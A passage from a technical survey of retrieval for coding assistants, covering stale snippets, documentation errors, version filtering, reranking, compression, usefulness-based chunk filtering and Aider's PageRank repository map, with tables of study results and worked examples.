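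| Model | Two distracting passages: correct (%) | Two distracting passages: wrong (%) | One outdated, one distracting: correct (%) | One outdated, one distracting: wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 | 4.3 | 81.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 | 4.9 | 66.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2 | 4.1 | 54.5 | 19.9 |

Replacing one distracting passage with an outdated one lowered the models' accuracy by 12 to 23 points. Adding more distracting passages had little effect by comparison. Llama 3.1 70B still answered 92.6% of questions correctly with six of them.

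The order of the passages affected scores in this test. With only the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.1% when the current one came first and 75.1% when it came last. Qwen2.5 7B did better when the current passage came last, scoring 70.0% compared with 42.1% when it came first. The results of Weng and colleagues don't contradict this, since 17 cases could easily be too few to reveal a moderate effect of order.

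### Errors in API documentation

Documentation can also be incomplete or wrong from the start. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, tested which faults matter. They chose Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy, four Python libraries that models probably know less well. For each of 1,017 library functions, they took a code example from the documentation and removed the line that called the function. A model then had to write a call that produced the expected output, and the researchers ran the completed code to check it.

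Without documentation, the four models passed an average of 18.5% of the Polars tasks. With five pages found by BM25, they passed 59.1%, a relative gain of 220%. Ivy had a smaller relative gain of 83%, from 41.4% to 75.7%. Its functions resemble those of popular machine learning libraries, which may be why the models did better on it without documentation. Retrieval also helped with Pandas, a very popular library, raising the average from 56.3% to 80.0%.

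These gains are close to a best case. Chen and colleagues made the task from a complete example and left that example in the right page, so a model that received the page could copy the missing line. They did this to find the upper limit of what retrieval could achieve.

They then damaged the documentation in seven ways. They deleted the description, the parameter list or the code example. They prefixed the function's name with `func_` or replaced it with a synonym, either in the example or in the surrounding text. They also added an invented parameter or renamed the real ones, but only in the text. The table gives the relative change in pass rate, averaged over the four libraries, with five retrieved pages in the prompt.

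| Fault in the documentation | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (%) | GPT-4o mini (%) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (%) | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code example | −58 | −68 | −75 | −67 |
| No description | 0 | +3 | −10 | −7 |
| No parameter list | +3 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| `func_` before the name, in the example | −5 | −37 | −13 | −37 |
| `func_` before the name, in the text | −3 | −3 | −8 | −3 |
| Synonym for the name, in the example | −5 | −3 | −8 | −13 |
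| Synonym for the name, in the text | −11 | −14 | −12 | −7 |
| Invented parameter | −2 | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Renamed parameters | −13 | −14 | −10 | −5 |

The models coped well with a missing parameter list or an invented parameter, and Chen and colleagues conclude that models can tolerate mild errors. Two of the models coped less well with a wrong name in the example. On Ibis, adding `func_` to the name cut GPT-4o mini's pass rate from 63% to 10%, even though the text on the same page had the correct name. Using a synonym lowered the rate less, perhaps because a name that differs completely from the one in the text is easier to recognise as a mistake.

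Renamed parameters are the closest match to stale documentation. The losses were modest, but the examples still showed the correct usage, and Python often accepts arguments by position. Neither would protect a developer who follows an outdated example to call `fetch_with_retry`, because the caller has to pass `max_attempts` by name.

Deleting the examples did harm mainly by making the right page harder to find. The query was the code around the missing line, and that code closely matched the example on the right page. Without examples, BM25 ranked that page in its top five for only 7% of Ivy tasks, down from 83%. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-Coder 32B the right page directly, deleting the example lowered its pass rate on Ivy only from 90% to 84%. On Polars, the rate still fell from 88% to 59%, so examples also helped the model write the call.

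An example written for a different task can mislead the model. Chen and colleagues tested this on 133 Ivy functions that had several examples, giving the model the right page but with an example that did not match the task.

| Model | No page (%) | Page with a mismatched example (%) | Page without an example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 55.6 | 83.5 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.6 | 79.0 | 82.7 |
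| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6 | 69.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44.4 | 66.2 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 57.9 | 85.0 | 83.5 |

The page helped all five models, but four of them did better without its example. In one task, the correct call needed the setting `SAME`, but the example used `VALID`, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B copied `VALID`. After the researchers added four more examples, two with each setting, it wrote the correct call. Only the model trained to reason before answering did better with the mismatched example, and its gain of 1.5 points amounts to two tasks, so it may be due to chance.

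### Correct documentation and outdated memory

A model given accurate, current documentation may still rely on what it learned in training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* tested 11 models on 270 changes to widely used Python libraries, all from versions released after the models' training data ended. The models were GPT-4o mini and open models with up to 34 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's strongest systems.

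With only a short description of the change, 74.6% of the generated programs made at least some use of the new or changed function, and 42.6% of those programs ran. With full documentation, 92.9% made at least some use of it, and 66.4% of those ran. The share of all generated programs that both used the function and ran was therefore about 32% with the description and 62% with full documentation.

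Models had the most trouble with small changes to familiar functions. With full documentation, about 77% of programs ran when they adopted a replacement for a deprecated function, compared with 58% when they adopted a change to a function's name, parameters or return type. Adding the documentation lowered GPT-4o mini's rate for these modified functions from 77.7% to 70.2%. Having the models reason first and then check their own code raised the overall rate from 66.4% to about 74%. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of the remaining failures among programs that had used the update.

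A popular library's old interface usually appears many times in a model's training data, and what the model learned from it competes with the new documentation. A company's private helper doesn't appear in that data, so a stale snippet may have more influence on private code because the model has learned nothing that could contradict it.

### Documentation for the wrong version

The newest documentation is wrong for projects that deliberately stay on an older version of a library. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests this case by giving a model a programming problem and a required library version, then running hidden tests on the code the model writes. According to *When LLMs Lag Behind*, leading models solved only 48–51% of these problems.

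Stuhlmann and colleagues tested a remedy on 869 questions about open-source software, drawn from 882 versions of documentation pages and changelogs. Their program stores the document's name and version with each chunk it indexes. A language model then extracts the document and version from each question, and the program searches only the chunks that match both. This keeps a page for PyTorch 2.5 out of a prompt about version 2.0, no matter how similar the text is.

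With GPT-5.4 mini, ordinary embedding search led to correct answers for 40.5% of the questions. The version filter raised this to 85.5%.

The full system reached 94.4% because it also indexed the changes between versions. Suppose a developer asks when TensorRT-LLM, a library for running language models, added a certain feature. Every page after the change describes the feature, but no page gives the version that introduced it. The system therefore compares consecutive versions during indexing and stores each difference as a separate entry. GPT-5.4 mini answered 86% of such questions correctly with these entries and 59% without them.

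The gap between 40.5% and 85.5% overstates how much a filter would help with everyday questions. The researchers sampled six types of question about equally, and four of the six depend on versions or changes. One type is about which versions exist, and ordinary search is poorly suited to answering it. The filter also has to be given the right version, which developers often don't mention. An assistant could read it from the project's list of dependencies, but the study did not test this. It also did not test projects that maintain several release lines in parallel.

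### Freshness checks

Filtering by version has worked for documentation. For code inside a repository, the nearest equivalent would be to label each snippet with the commit it came from. Weng and colleagues suggest this, along with recording when the index was built, but they have not tested either. A commit label would miss the developer's uncommitted edits.

Labels alone may not be enough if the model has to interpret them. All the passages in the tests by Ouyang and colleagues had dates, but Llama 3.1 70B still gave a wrong answer 14.1% of the time when an outdated passage was present. The researchers did not repeat the test without dates, so the benefit of the labels is unknown. Weng and colleagues may have seen the same problem in a preliminary run, where the snippets' labels happened to contain words that could reveal which condition they belonged to. Each model still wrote the old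 call in 14 of 17 stale-only cases. They discarded that run, and the prompt had not told the models to use the labels, so it is not a fair test.

Another option is to rank older documents lower. When Ouyang and colleagues added such a penalty to their search engine, the share of questions with an outdated document in the first five results fell from 88.4% to 49.5%, but the share with a current document also fell, from 87.1% to 70.2%. The penalty could work even less well for code, because a function that nobody has edited for ten years may still be current. Dates don't reliably separate software versions either, since Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day.

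Refreshing the index more often addresses the cause, but none of these studies measured how the interval between updates affects errors. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a recent change may be missing from the results because the index is out of date, and that developers who mistake this for bad ranking will try to fix the wrong part. She recommends recording the index version with every search, which would let developers distinguish an outdated index from bad ranking.

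Weng and colleagues also propose checking that the results include current code before the model writes anything. An assistant could look up `fetch_with_retry` in the developer's open files and add the definition it finds there. The check itself is untested, but in their experiment, adding the current snippet reduced Qwen's outdated calls from 15 to 4 and GPT-4.1 mini's from 13 to 5.

Neither this check nor a fresh index removes old text that is still in the project. An up-to-date index will still return the deprecated copy of `fetch_with_retry` until someone deletes it, and a help page that lists `retries` until someone corrects it.

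## Reranking, compressing and filtering retrieved passages

When a search returns the old copy of `fetch_with_retry`, a program can still keep it out of the prompt by reranking the results and dropping the lowest, compressing them, or filtering out those likely to harm the answer. It can also discard all the results and let the model answer without them.

### How a cross-encoder reranks passages

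An embedding model never reads the question and a chunk together, because the indexer computes the chunk's vector before anyone asks a question.

A cross-encoder, the most common kind of reranker, reads the question and one passage as a single text. In every layer, each word of the question can attend to each word of the passage, so the network can connect "three attempts" directly with `max_attempts`. A final layer turns the result into a relevance score. The score depends on the question, so the system can't compute it in advance, and scoring a whole repository this way would be far too slow. Ke and colleagues used a typical arrangement:

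1. A fast search returns 20 passages.
2. The reranker scores each passage together with the question.
3. The program sorts the passages by their new scores and puts the top three in the prompt.

On their hardware, BM25 took less than 10 milliseconds per query, embedding search took 205, and the cross-encoder took 815.

Suppose the developer asks how to make `fetch_with_retry` give up after three attempts. Only two passages in the repository are relevant: the current definition and a test that calls the function. The invented scores below are for the five highest-scoring of the 20 passages.

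| Passage | Rank in the first search | Reranker's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stale definition, with `retries` | 1 | 0.96 |
| `upload_with_retry` | 2 | 0.41 |
| Old changelog entry | 3 | 0.58 |
| Current definition, with `max_attempts` | 4 | 0.94 |
| Test that passes `max_attempts=3` | 9 | 0.90 |

Without the reranker, the prompt contains the first three passages, and retrieval precision and recall are both 0. With the reranker, it contains the stale definition, the current definition and the test. Precision rises to 2/3 and recall to 1, but the stale definition is still in first place. It names the right function and seems to answer the question, so a relevance score gives no reason to remove it. Amiraz and colleagues also found that reranking real search results made the irrelevant passages near the top more distracting.

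The developer is still better off. In the stale-snippet experiment, models wrote far fewer outdated calls when the current definition was also in the prompt.

### Reranked passages and reranked programs

Ke and colleagues tested two rerankers on code. BGE-Reranker is a cross-encoder, and Qwen3-Reranker is a small language model that rates relevance when prompted. The table shows pass rates on APPS programming problems and DebugBench repair tasks, again weighted toward harder problems.

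| Task and search method | No reranker | BGE-Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, BM25 | 38.00 | 33.36 | 34.72 |
| APPS, GTE embeddings | 34.45 | 32.72 | 34.09 |
| DebugBench, BM25 | 76.53 | 76.76 | 72.32 |
| DebugBench, GTE embeddings | 76.37 | 75.55 | 73.27 |

Reranking the BM25 results cut the APPS score by 12.2% with one reranker and 8.6% with the other. Even with the weakest embedding model, BGE-Reranker lowered the APPS score from 25.82 to 23.82. The only gain in the table, 0.23 points on repair, amounts to less than one of the 300 programs. BGE-Reranker also lowered scores on the 100 problems from after January 2025.

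The researchers suggest that BM25 had already ordered the passages well and that the rerankers disturbed this order. That can't explain the loss with the weak embedding model. They also suggest that the rerankers' scores don't reflect the algorithm a problem needs, which could affect results from any search method. However, reranking BM25 results clearly helped with the general-knowledge questions that Cuconasu and colleagues tested.

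Seddik and colleagues got their largest gains from reranking, which seems to contradict the result for code, but their reranker compares finished programs instead of passages. For each exercise, a model writes one program without retrieved text and five more, each with the results of a different retrieval method. The system discards programs that Python can't parse or that raise an error when run, then picks the remaining program whose embedding is closest to that of the task description. The table shows average pass rates for the five small open models.

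| Method | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| Best single retrieval method | 55.0 | 48.2 |
| Reranked programs | 59.8 | 60.6 |
| Perfect choice among the programs | 69.8 | 63.0 |

Scores rose sharply on string processing and data structures, the two topics where retrieval had done more harm than good. One candidate came from a prompt without retrieved text, so the system could avoid the effects of a bad search by choosing that candidate. A reranker that always keeps three passages will keep three bad ones if all 20 retrieved passages are bad. This difference is probably the main reason the two studies disagree.

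The comparison also favours reranked programs, because the system has six attempts at each task and the other methods have one. Even with the extra attempts, the average for the four commercial models rose only from 86.6% without retrieval to 86.7% on HumanEval, and from 76.6% to 77.6% on MBPP. Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower on both sets than it did without retrieval.

The two studies' results are consistent on algorithmic problems. In mathematics, optimisation and algorithms, the reranked programs passed less often than programs written with the best retrieval method alone. A program with the wrong algorithm can resemble the task description as closely as one with the right algorithm. APPS also contains many algorithmic problems, so resemblance to the question may be a poor basis for ranking both passages and programs there.

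### Compression and duplicates

Another option is to keep more passages but shorten them. Ke and colleagues tested two ways to do this. LLMLingua-2 uses a small language model to delete the tokens that seem least essential to the query. This is risky for code because deleting the asterisk from `fetch_with_retry(url, *, max_attempts=5)`, for example, would remove the only sign that callers must pass `max_attempts` by name. The other method, adapted from a system called Recomp, cuts the retrieved documents into pieces, scores them for relevance, and has DeepSeek-V3 summarise the highest-scoring ones.

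On APPS, every method did better as its token budget grew. The best version, which scored the pieces with a model trained on code, peaked at around 8,000 tokens, and the researchers recommend at least that much. That is surprisingly large for compression, since three ordinary passages added only about 2,200 tokens to an APPS prompt. But in the summarising method, the budget applies to the text that DeepSeek-V3 reads, about 40 pieces, rather than the shorter summary it writes. A small budget probably fails because the method discards useful pieces before DeepSeek-V3 summarises the rest.

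On program repair, two versions of the summarising method had higher pass rates than uncompressed retrieval, and the researchers conclude that compression filtered out noise. But DeepSeek-V3 is also good at programming, so its summaries may have included part of the solution. The repaired programs became less similar to the reference solutions as the budget grew. When the task was to summarise ordinary code, every compression method did worse than uncompressed text.

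The researchers advise using compression only when the prompt has a strict length limit, and otherwise choosing a model that accepts longer prompts. Longer prompts suit strong models better than small ones, which can lose accuracy from length alone, as Du and colleagues showed.

Duplicate code is easier to shorten safely. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Knowledge Density via Hierarchical Context Pruning for Retrieval-Augmented Repository-Level Code Completion*, built SaraCoder, which starts with more snippets than it needs and keeps the quarter most similar to the unfinished code. It deletes exact copies, compares the structure of the rest, and then selects snippets one at a time by

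$$\text{next}=\arg\max_{c}\Big[\lambda\,s(c,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{c'\in K}s(c,c')\Big].$$

Here *s*(*c*, *q*) is the snippet's relevance to the query, and *K* is the set of snippets already selected. The second term penalises a snippet for resembling one of them, and *λ* sets the weight of relevance relative to variety. SaraCoder fills the space it saves with definitions from other files that the unfinished code depends on. It produced better completions than RepoCoder and another retrieval system, GraphCoder, without using more tokens.

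Selecting for variety can exclude the current version of a function when the program has already selected an outdated one. In an invented example, *λ* is 0.5 and the program has already selected the old definition of `fetch_with_retry`. The current definition has a relevance of 0.94 but a similarity of 0.98 to the old one, so it scores 0.47 − 0.49 = −0.02. `upload_with_retry` has a relevance of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.50, so it scores 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 and the program selects it instead. The definitions that SaraCoder adds might include the current version, provided the developer's file imports it.

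### Scoring passages by usefulness

A passage's usefulness is its effect on the answer, as distinct from its relevance, which is how well it matches the question. Sorokin and colleagues measured usefulness as the change a passage makes to the log-probability of the correct answer. A working assistant can't compute this because it doesn't have the correct answer. But researchers can compute it for existing code, label many passages, and train a filter to predict the labels.

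Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, did this with a relative version of the score:

$$S(c)=\frac{\log p(y^*\mid q,c)-\log p(y^*\mid q)}{\left|\log p(y^*\mid q)\right|}.$$

Here *y*\* is the correct completion, *c* the chunk and *q* the code already in the developer's file. (Their formula leaves out the absolute value, but log-probabilities are negative, so without it a useful chunk would score below zero.) They label a chunk positive if *S* is above 10%, negative if it is below −5%, and neutral otherwise. Suppose the log-probability of the correct call is −2.0 with no chunk in the prompt:

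| Chunk added | Log-probability of the correct call | *S* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current definition | −0.5 | +75% | Positive |
| `format_invoice_date` | −2.04 | −2% | Neutral |
| Stale definition | −3.0 | −50% | Negative |

This score separates the stale definition from the current one, which the cross-encoder's relevance score does not. The relative version exaggerates small changes when the model is already confident. If the log-probability goes from −0.10 to −0.11, the chunk counts as clearly negative, although the probability of the correct answer has fallen only from 90.5% to 89.6%.

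Li and colleagues labelled the first ten chunks retrieved for each API-call task in RepoEval, a benchmark of Python repositories. Only 15% of the chunks were positive and 5.6% were negative, but nearly a fifth of the tasks had at least one negative chunk. They then removed chunks by label and had StarCoderBase-3B, a small code model, complete the calls.

| Chunks in the prompt | Exact match (%) |
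|---|---|
| All ten | 47.27 |
| All except neutral | 47.02 |
| Positive only | 49.47 |
| All except negative | 49.96 |

Removing the neutral chunks, nearly four fifths of the total, made almost no difference, but removing the few negative ones raised the score by 2.7 points. At least for code completion, most retrieval noise seems only to waste space, and a small part of it causes most of the harm.

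To build a filter that works without the correct answer, the researchers collected 43,000 completion tasks from about 6,000 Python repositories and labelled more than 400,000 chunks. They trained code models to predict each chunk's label and whether the prompt already contained enough information. The resulting filter, CodeFilter, first determines whether to search. If it searches, it goes through the retrieved chunks in order, keeps those it predicts to be positive, and stops when it has enough information.

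The table shows its results when the model could see the code on both sides of the gap. It also includes Repoformer, an earlier system that decides whether to retrieve but does not filter what it retrieves. The function scores are pass rates, and the others are exact-match scores.

| Retrieved code | StarCoderBase-7B: lines | API calls | Functions | CodeLlama-7B: lines | API calls | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
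| None | 50.50 | 40.71 | 24.18 | 50.69 | 40.34 | 23.74 |
| All ten chunks | 58.56 | 48.16 | 29.23 | 59.06 | 47.59 | 28.79 |
| Repoformer | 59.25 | 49.47 | 31.21 | 59.19 | 48.34 | 32.09 |
| CodeFilter | 61.44 | 51.09 | 33.41 | 62.56 | 51.53 | 31.65 |

CodeFilter did best in five of the six columns and shortened the retrieved text by almost 80%. It helped most on tasks with a negative chunk among the first ten. On API calls of that kind, StarCoderBase-7B scored 11.0% with no retrieved code, 10.6% with all ten chunks and 22.8% with CodeFilter. The gains were smaller when the model had only the code before the cursor, as when a developer is typing at the end of a file. In that setting, CodeLlama-7B's score on API calls rose only from 40.9% to 41.5%. The researchers suggest that it is harder to judge which chunks will help when the purpose of the unfinished code is unclear.

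Filtering accounts for only part of these gains, because the same training also taught the models to complete code. In another test, the 3-billion-parameter version of CodeFilter selected the chunks and an ordinary CodeLlama-7B wrote the completion. The score on API calls rose from 47.59% to 49.22%, while a CodeLlama-7B that had received the training itself scored 51.53%. Filtering by the smaller model thus accounts for 1.6 of the 3.9 percentage points gained. The rest may have come from training on completion, or from the larger model selecting chunks more accurately.

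The same small filter raised GPT-3.5's score from 34.2% to 36.3%, but DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model in the test, went only from 54.9% to 55.0%. Stronger models may need such filters mainly to save tokens. CodeFilter also made generation 23–51% slower, though it reduced retrieval time by 22–41% because it skipped some searches.

### Passages that depend on each other

CodeFilter's training labels come from scoring each chunk alone, but some chunks are useful only in combination. Suppose one chunk defines a function that takes a settings object, and another defines the object. Alone, the first might score 0.2 for usefulness and the second 0, while together they score 1.0. A filter trained on individual scores would treat the second chunk as neutral and discard it.

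Huo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RepoShapley*, address this with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's result among its members. For *n* chunks, the value of chunk *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where *N* is the set of all *n* chunks, and *v*(*S*) is the usefulness of the chunks in *S* together. The formula averages what chunk *i* adds over every order in which the chunks could join the prompt. In the example, the function's chunk adds 0.2 if it comes first and 1.0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.6. The object's chunk adds 0 or 0.8, so its value is 0.4, and the filter now has a reason to keep it.

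The harm a retrieved chunk does also depends on the other chunks in the prompt. A stale definition does less damage when the current one is also there, and a filter that scores each chunk separately can't account for this.

Ten chunks form 1,024 possible sets, and testing every set with a language model would be slow. RepoShapley therefore uses a faster calculation to estimate how chunks reinforce or interfere with each other. It computes exact Shapley values only for small sets of results, then checks a limited number of promising combinations with the language model. Huo and colleagues report better completions, less harmful context and fewer unnecessary searches on several benchmarks and models.

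*Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes examples in which several passages each led a model to the correct answer when given alone, but to a wrong answer when given together. Even a perfect relevance filter would have kept them all.

The LDAR system chooses a whole set of passages at once, without processing their text. It sorts the passages by similarity to the question and gives the list of scores to a small neural network. The network picks the lower and upper limits of a band, such as the 70th and 95th percentiles, and the language model receives every passage in between. During training, the network is rewarded only when the language model answers correctly. When the network instead accepted or rejected each passage separately, it learned to include nearly all of them, probably because there were too many combinations to explore.

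The table shows average scores on four kinds of question about novels, financial statements and academic papers of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Text in the prompt | Five open models | Four commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Five passages after reranking | 54.7 | 64.4 |
| Whole document | 43.7 | 70.0 |
| Band chosen by LDAR | 61.6 | 76.2 |

LDAR used about a quarter of the full text for the open models and half for the commercial ones, so it learned to give more text to models that can handle it. It did worse than five reranked passages on questions whose answer was not in the document, which the model should have declined. The commercial models scored 65.9 on these questions with LDAR and 74.1 with the reranked passages. Shim and colleagues had left such questions out of training because the network would otherwise learn to retrieve nothing useful so that the model refused.

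LDAR has not been tried on code, and its design is unlikely to help with stale definitions. The old and current versions of `fetch_with_retry` have almost the same similarity to the question, so the band will usually include both or exclude both.

### Asking a language model to judge

Developers can filter passages without training a filter by asking a language model to rate each one. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (November 2026) tested how much of this assessment is worthwhile. A model rated each document's relevance from 0 to 5, and the highest-rated documents went into the prompt. "Single pass" means one rating per document, so 20 documents need 20 calls to the model. The study used three sets of general questions and five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

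The gains were largest when the prompt had room for only a few documents. On questions whose search results contradict each other, Mistral-7B scored 56.1% with the first three documents and 63.7% with the three rated highest, and Llama-3.1-70B gained 11.4 points from the same change. When the prompt had room for ten documents, there was almost nothing left to remove, and the gain shrank to one or two points. Keeping the chosen documents in their original order worked at least as well as sorting them by rating, so the benefit came from which documents the model left out.

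More elaborate judging was not reliably better than the single rating. Averaging three quality ratings per document gave 64.1%. Checking whether the documents agreed with each other, and favouring recent and widely supported claims, gave 65.8%. This is discouraging for handling stale passages, since the extra checks were designed for the kind of conflict such passages cause and many of the documents carried dates.

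Judging also removed only part of the harm from misleading text. It raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 41.6% to 47.8% when the added passages supported a plausible wrong answer, and from 71.4% to 78.2% when they belonged to other questions. Because the gains were similar, accuracy remained about 30 points lower with the misleading passages.

Cross-encoders worked about as well as the language model's ratings, without extra calls to the model. With five documents in the prompt, a BGE cross-encoder raised Mistral-7B's score on Natural Questions from 32.6% to 36.2%, while the model's own ratings raised it to 33.8%. But a similar reranker lowered every APPS score in Ke and colleagues' tests, probably because rerankers handle programming problems poorly.

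A judge can also make it safer to keep fewer passages. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) trained a classifier to estimate from the question whether the answer needed two, three or four facts. Their system then retrieved that many passages instead of always retrieving five. The table gives F1 scores after a search with reranking. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer.

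| Passages in the prompt | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | MultihopRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 0.260 | 0.576 | 0.645 |
| First two to four, as the classifier predicts | 0.243 | 0.572 | 0.655 |
| Same number, chosen by a language model | 0.283 | 0.625 | 0.666 |

Shortening the list of passages raised precision but lowered recall, because the search had often ranked a necessary passage fourth or fifth. On two of the three datasets, the lost recall outweighed the gain in precision. Better predictions of how many passages to keep would not have solved the problem, since with embedding search on MuSiQue the score fell from 0.221 to 0.200 even when the system was given the right number in advance. Once a 12-billion-parameter model read the candidates and chose which to keep, shorter prompts gave better answers on all three datasets. When Iratni and colleagues had that model choose the number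 of passages as well, its score on MuSiQue fell to 0.212.

### Deciding not to retrieve

If every retrieved passage is noise, the best filter returns nothing, and a system that predicts this could skip the search. Repoformer introduced this idea to code completion in 2024, using the unfinished code to determine whether to search other files.

In Li and colleagues' tests, Repoformer shortened the retrieved text by about 30% on average and usually improved completions when the model was given the code on both sides of the gap. When the model was given only the preceding code, Repoformer did 0.5 to 1.8 points worse at completing single lines than a system that always retrieved, with all four models tested. A system that decides whether to retrieve before searching cannot know what the search would find.

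Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, measured how much such a decision improves with more information. They define the gain from retrieval as

$$\text{gain}=\log\frac{Q_{\text{with}}+\epsilon}{Q_{\text{without}}+\epsilon},$$

where *Q* is the quality of the answer with or without retrieved passages, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If retrieval doubles the quality from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is log 2, or 0.69. If it halves the quality, the gain is −0.69. The average gain was positive, but more than 30% of the questions in HotpotQA had a negative one.

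The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual gains for Falcon3-10B with BM25 search. A perfect predictor would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

| Information used for the prediction | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How rare the question's words are | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| How far a reranker agrees with the search | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The question and the passages, read by a trained model | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
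| The language model's internal state before it answers | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| The question, the passages and the answer without retrieval | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| The same, plus the answer with retrieval | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Simple statistics about the question were almost useless as predictors. The best predictor compared both finished answers, much as Seddik and colleagues compared finished programs, but the system can make that comparison only after doing all the work it might have skipped.

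The language model processes the question once alone and once with the passages, and a small trained predictor uses the model's internal state to estimate the quality of each answer before the model writes anything. This avoids writing two answers but still requires the search. Dado and colleagues report that retrieving only when their predictors expected a gain produced better answers than always retrieving.

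They did not test code, where the decision to retrieve may depend mainly on whether the model's training could have covered the answer. Models can rarely predict the arguments of a project's own functions, so skipping retrieval would seldom help with code that calls them. Skipping it makes more sense for self-contained exercises, which strong models can usually solve without retrieved passages.

A company can also decide once for a whole task whether to use retrieval. EviCast, by Wang and colleagues, forecasts the average gain from each search method. It turns retrieval on only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above zero and the search method separates useful evidence from distractors. On HotpotQA, its forecasts differed from the real gain by an average of 2.75 F1 points. A version for questions that need several facts made the right decision for 23 of 24 set-ups on a third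 dataset. To use EviCast, a company would have to prepare test questions with labelled evidence for its own repository.

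## Repository maps and code graphs

A repository map is a short overview of a code base that fits a token budget. It usually lists names and signatures chosen by their links to other code. The developer's assistant might receive `def fetch_with_retry(url, *, max_attempts=5)` under the name of its file, along with the signatures of other functions that much of the project uses. Filters and rerankers can choose only among the passages that a search returned, but a repository map doesn't depend on that search.

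### How Aider builds its map

Aider is an open-source coding assistant that runs in a terminal. Aider's *Building a better repository map with tree sitter* (2023) explains the purpose of its map using the example of a request to make a class called `Foo` use the project's logging system, `BarLog`. The model has to read all of `Foo` to edit it, but it only needs to know how to call `BarLog`. Sending both files in full would waste space on the inner workings of `BarLog`.

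*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) uses Aider's source code to describe the method. The exact weights below come from *repo-mapper 0.0.1* on Docs.rs, which is a specification for another program. That program's developers reverse-engineered the specification mainly from the same code.

1. Tree-sitter, a parser for many programming languages, finds the definitions in each file, such as functions and classes, and the references, such as calls.
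2. The program builds a graph with one node per file. If `cli` refers to a name that `utils` defines, it draws a link from `cli` to `utils`.
3. It gives each link a weight of *m*√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the first file uses the name. The multiplier *m* starts at 1 and changes according to the rules below.
4. PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, scores each file by the links that lead to it.
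5. The program divides each file's score among the definitions it refers to, in proportion to the weights, and sorts the definitions by the total they receive.
6. A binary search finds how many of the top definitions fit the token budget.

| Condition | Effect on *m* |
|---|---|
| The conversation mentions the name | × 10 |
| The name is long and compound, like `fetch_with_retry` | × 10 |
| The reference comes from a file in the chat | × 50 |
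| The name begins with an underscore | × 0.1 |
| More than five files define the name | × 0.1 |

A file is "in the chat" if the user has added its full text to the conversation. The last rule reduces the influence of names such as `run` and `close`, which many files define.

PageRank can be pictured as a reader who follows references from file to file and sometimes jumps to a file at random. A file's rank is the share of time the reader spends there:

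$$R(j)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\left(\sum_{i\to j}\frac{w_{ij}}{W_i}\,R(i)+\frac{D}{N}\right).$$

Here *N* is the number of files, *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight of the links from file *i* to file *j*, and *W<sub>i</sub>* is the total weight of links from *i*. *D* is the combined rank of files with no outgoing links, which the formula spreads evenly. The damping factor *d* is the chance of following a link instead of jumping. Aider uses 0.85, the default in NetworkX, the Python library that does the calculation.

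### A project with three files

Suppose `cli` calls `load_report` in `api` and `fetch_with_retry` in `utils`. `api` also calls `fetch_with_retry`, and `utils` refers to nothing. With equal weights, the ranks *c*, *a* and *u* of the three files satisfy

$$c=0.05+\frac{0.85\,u}{3},\qquad a=c+0.85\cdot\frac{c}{2},\qquad u=c+0.85\left(\frac{c}{2}+a\right).$$

Nothing refers to `cli`, so it receives only the base amount that every file gets. `api` also receives half of what `cli` passes on, and `utils` receives the other half plus everything that `api` passes on. The first column of the table gives the solution.

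| | Equal weights | User mentions `load_report` | `cli` is in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of `cli` | 0.198 | 0.187 | 0.452 |
| Rank of `api` | 0.282 | 0.331 | 0.192 |
| Rank of `utils` | 0.521 | 0.482 | 0.356 |
| Score of `load_report` | 0.099 | 0.170 | 0.226 |
| Score of `fetch_with_retry` | 0.380 | 0.348 | 0.418 |

If the user mentions `load_report`, the link from `cli` to `api` counts ten times as much as the link from `cli` to `utils`. This raises the rank of `api` from 0.282 to 0.331 and the score of `load_report` by about 70%. `fetch_with_retry` still comes first because two files use it.

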